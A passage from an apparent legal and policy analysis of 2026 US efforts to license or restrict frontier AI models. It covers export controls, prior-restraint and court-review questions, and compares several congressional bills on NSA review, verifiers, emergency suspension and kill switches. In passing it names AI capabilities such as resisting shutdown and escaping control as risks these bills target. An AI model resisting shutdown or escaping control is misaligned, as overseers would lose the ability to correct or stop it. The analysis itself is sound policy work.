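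Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of ordinary software as an export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

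Even if Commerce is right, export law is a poor substitute for a general licensing law. It doesn't prevent sales to Americans, who lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't check nationalities. It also exempts software that is already widely available, so it may not cover open-weight models after release.

### Getting a court to look at it

A company that wanted to challenge such a letter would have fewer options than a drug maker. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, hearings and court review (summarised in PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure*). Those decisions are also exempt from the rule in *Greenwich Collieries* that whoever proposes an order bears the burden of proof. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure,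 concluded that a similar exemption in the earlier export law was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it, but Congress included one in the 2018 Act.

A company can still argue that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June on the ground that the statute had been exceeded, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce dropped the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the case was moot. Constitutional claims have had some success. In a separate dispute, a federal judge held in March that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers but could not punish Anthropic for speaking up about how the military should use the company's technology, as Jones Walker reports. The government appealed that ruling.

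OpenAI would have had even less to challenge over GPT-5.6, because it had agreed to a request. Executive Order 14409 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### Permission to publish

Requiring permission to release a model also raises a free-speech question. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking until an official allows it, instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish a model might be a prior restraint if the model counts as speech.

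The best-known precedent also came from export controls. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled.

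*Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, but other courts have adopted much of its reasoning. In 2001 one of them agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's comparison to a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing one to somebody may be the best way to explain how it works.

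His argument is a weaker defense of the June controls. He reasoned that most people don't need the weights because they can use a model over the internet, but Lutnick's letter cut off that use. He also accepted that users may have rights, as they would if the government banned a video game. A customer who writes with Fable may therefore have a better claim than a developer who wants to publish model weights.

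Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect courts not to protect model weights as speech. (Scher works at MIRI, which favours strict controls on AI.) They think a licensing system would probably survive in court even if models did count as speech, because its procedures would protect applicants. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

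In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt court review, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Courts are more lenient with permits that don't depend on what somebody says. But if they applied the film rules to AI models, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous. Congress could not then use a licence for its main purpose, which is to make developers prove that a model is safe before they publish it.

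Mark and Scher consider this a smaller obstacle than administrative law. They conclude that an agency would need a new act of Congress to run a licensing system, and that even then ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

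## June to December 2026: the bills before Congress

If Mark and Scher are right, only Congress can create a licensing system, but most of the AI bills of 2026 would not do so. Several would let the government examine a model before release or stop a dangerous one afterwards. Very few would keep a model off the market until someone had shown that it was safe.

Six proposals cover most of the range of approaches. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligence, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the National Security Agency (NSA) to review models before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*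 (U.S. Senate, 2026), would only give the NSA access to the models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) relies on private verifiers and an emergency power to suspend models. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Anthropic has also written a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

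| Proposal | Trigger | Who must prove what | Who decides | If the government is silent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI development | Left to a new agency's rules | The new agency | Development stays paused | Proposed |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | The developer supplies evidence and generally has to follow recommendations | NSA | Release allowed after the deadline | In House committees |
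| Warner, S. 5061 | Release of a model with seriously risky capabilities | Nobody; the developer gives access | The developer | Release allowed after 21 days | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | The government must justify a suspension | Secretary of Commerce | Model stays available | In House committees, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of training compute and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer must keep the ability to shut down | Homeland Security | Model stays available | In a House committee |
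| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending | The government must show a near-term catastrophic risk | A federal judge | Model stays available | Private draft |

### A ban and a pause

The Sanders-Casar proposal treats superintelligence more strictly than a licensing regime would, because no amount of evidence could get a system approved. It defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term usually means something far more capable than people, but under this definition a model about as good as an ordinary professional at most office work might count.

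Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established rules and "model review processes". If Congress passed the law and then took three years to fund and staff the agency, developers would have to wait three years. Under drug law, by contrast, companies can develop and test a product while they wait for approval to sell it.

The summary leaves open whether the review process, once the agency is ready, would end in approval or refusal, which would make it a licence, or only in a report. The agency would monitor models throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

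Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework also comes close to licensing. A charter is government permission for a company to operate, and the government can attach conditions to it.

### Sixty days for the NSA

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the American AI Security Act, would require the strongest review of any proposal that would let development continue. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could extend the period by another 30.

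MeriTalk reports that release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could release anyway if the government missed the deadline for the required review. The bill would therefore create a notice rule, as the 1938 drug law did.

Frances Kelsey could keep restarting the 60-day review clock under the 1938 drug law, but an NSA reviewer with similar doubts would have two months at most. That may be enough time to find a known kind of danger, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues, eight weeks was barely enough for the laboratory work.

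Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a reasonable objection to relying on private verifiers for classified weapons tests. But it depends on the government having enough capacity itself, and under this bill a shortage of government testers would mean more unreviewed models on the market.

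### Access without a veto

Warner's S. 5061 would require developers to give the NSA everything needed to run a frontier model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. Like S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it is an access rule. The NSA would share guidance to inform "voluntary" fixes, but the developer could ignore it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that release doesn't depend on the NSA finishing its tests and that the bill has no procedure for disputes about the results.

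The U.S. Senate bill defines a frontier model by what it can do instead of by training compute. A model counts if it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or if someone could modify it to do so. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the tests that decide which models qualify. A developer would have to work out before release whether its model is covered, and the provision on modified models might include a great many.

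An access rule can do some good even without a power to refuse. The bill would let operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure use a new model to test their own systems in a secure environment. If a water company found a way into its network this way, it would have up to three weeks to fix the problem before criminals could use the same model.

The penalties are weaker than they look. A developer that failed to give the NSA access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but the Attorney General would first have to offer it seven days to comply, which it could do by withdrawing the model and providing access. A company could therefore release a model early, get caught, and avoid enforcement by complying within the week. Withdrawal would do little if the company had already published the weights.

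Warner also has a bill that would give a safety board 45 days of access to a model. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on 29 September.

### Licensing the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create a licence for the organisations that check AI companies, not for the companies themselves. An independent verification organisation would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get it, the organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for assessing developers. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard.

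The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. A company moves up only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test, each based on its total for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
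| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

All three tiers apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to. The tiers partly address the moat claim, since a small newcomer would never have to hire a verifier. But under the double test, a start-up that had spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic's framework would cover that company, because it applies to developers with either high revenue or high spending.

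Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, which is odd, because those improvements are the main reason a threshold might need to be lowered. Until Congress lowered the threshold, even the emergency power would not cover a dangerous model trained below it. The restriction does protect small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow".

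Under the bill, a large developer could not build, release or run a frontier model without registering each year and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but the company would only provide details such as its address and owners, and officials would have no power to reject a registration because a model is dangerous. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day.

The verifier would report to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on whether it was adequate. Nothing in this procedure would delay a release. The bill also doesn't explicitly require the developer to make the recommended changes, though regulations might require some.

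Developers would choose their own verifiers, so they would have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The threat of losing a licence would discourage verifiers from being lenient, as would conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write. Lawsuits would do little to discourage it, because a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may be necessary to attract verifiers, much as the Price-Anderson Act was to attract reactor builders.

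The start date also depends on the government. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take clients. If the Under Secretary never licensed a verifier, the requirement would never take effect.

### Benefits against catastrophe

The verifier would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both the likelihood and the size of the benefits and harms. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

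Suppose a model has anticipated benefits worth $30 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected damage is 0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion, so the model passes. At 2%, the expected damage is $40 billion and it fails. Nobody has the data to tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 2% chance, so two careful verifiers could easily disagree.

The test also doesn't require cheap improvements. A $100 million safeguard that cut the chance from 1% to 0.1% would prevent $18 billion of expected damage, but the test wouldn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it. A better test would be whether any further precaution was worth its cost.

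The reactor standard of adequate protection suits frontier AI better than the drug standard, because the victims of an AI disaster may never have used the model, unlike a patient who takes a risky drug. Still, a rule that ignored benefits could block a model that would save many lives.

### Suspending a model

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is separate from verification. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the model had passed its assessment. At this stage the bill does not mention benefits.

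The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days. A developer that asked for a hearing within ten days would get a decision within 30 days of asking, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order could then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding.

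Putting the burden on the Secretary protects developers less than it seems. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until it became final. Forty-five days is nearly as long as a leading model typically stays in first place. The bill also defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, so evidence of a serious existing risk might be enough, without showing that a disaster was about to happen.

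The bill would still give developers much more protection than Anthropic had in June, when it switched off Fable and Mythos because of one letter. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used any other means to restrict a model for that reason. But Commerce could try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping valuable technology from China.

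Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft would limit the government further. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model, and other agencies could not suspend one at all. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and meet damage thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. A president would find it harder to pressure a judge than a commerce secretary, but the judge would have to decide quickly on technical evidence while the model stayed available. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after what happened in June.

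The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials, and companies that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast notes that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have applied to it. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use.

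### One model under three bills

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 1 March, and the model might help a novice make a dangerous virus. The best estimate is that it doubles the novice's chance of success, but the evidence is also consistent with no effect or a fourfold increase. The developer has a filter that blocks most of the relevant questions, and nobody can settle the matter before March.

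Under S. 5061, the developer gives the NSA the model by 8 February. The NSA's testers are worried and advise a stronger filter. The developer disagrees and releases the model on 1 March anyway, which the bill allows.

Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, a developer that hands over the model on 8 February may have to wait until 9 April to release it if the NSA uses its extension. If the NSA recommends the stronger filter by its deadline, the developer generally has to add it before release. If the NSA is still debating the evidence at the deadline, the developer can release the model with the old filter.

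Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its test results and releases the model on 1 March. Its verifier decides on 5 March that the risk is imminent and has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Secretary issues a provisional order on 10 March, when the public has had the model for nine days. If the developer asks for a hearing that day, it gets a decision by 9 April. The Secretary can't prove that the model helps novices, but only has to support a finding of "foreseeable and material" risk, and a plausible fourfold increase might be enough. If it isn't enough, the order lapses within a week of the decision.

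Depending on the bill, the same evidence therefore leads to an immediate release, a conditional delay or a suspension after release. A drug-style licence would keep the model off the market until the developer resolved the doubt, which none of the three bills would do.

### A floor or a ceiling for the states

The longest fight in 2026 was about preemption, where federal law displaces state law. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws. Federal law can be a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which displaces only weaker rules. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could require a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

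On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two technology trade associations supported the draft, while critics of its preemption clause included the AFL-CIO union federation and the consumer group Public Citizen.

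State lawmakers objected too, and 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter. They feared that technology companies would use the freeze to attack state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) names Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, as one of the signers. Fiefia's own frontier AI bill had died in the Utah Senate after the White House opposed it.

Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. The new preemption clause covers fewer subjects (transparency, outside audits and incident reporting) but has no expiry date. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws.

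The section on audits covers any state requirement that a developer get outside "approval" before releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. As introduced, the bill would therefore appear to stop a state from creating a pre-market licence for frontier AI without creating a federal one, a consequence that the debate has mostly overlooked.

A single national rule would save companies money and prevent one large state from setting policy for everyone. Without one, that could easily happen, since a developer may find it impractical to keep a separate version of its model for California. But barring states from setting stricter rules leaves the public dependent on one federal agency. If a future Under Secretary licensed no verifiers, states could not fill the gap.

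On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum for state rules instead of a maximum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also expands incident reporting. The revision adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The original bill had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

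On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and set a floor for state law. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Her remark suggests that developers would bear a burden of proof, but the final text will determine whether a developer that fails to meet it could still release its model.

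### What the midterms change

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The old Congress sits until early January, when any bill it hasn't passed will expire. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lieu still wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the session ends. Senators have competing proposals, including a draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and a framework from Maria Cantwell.

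The new majorities make a federal ceiling less likely. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject one, and he is drafting a testing and audit bill that would set a floor. The new majorities do much less to raise the chances of a licence. Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI outline and Lieu's plan all focus on audits, disclosure or emergency powers, and only the Sanders-Casar proposal would stop development until the government was ready.

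President Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes, and he has objected to anything that might act as a "blocker" on American AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Maloy and Fiefia both want states to keep their powers over AI, so some Republicans may be more willing to support federal minimum standards than licensing.
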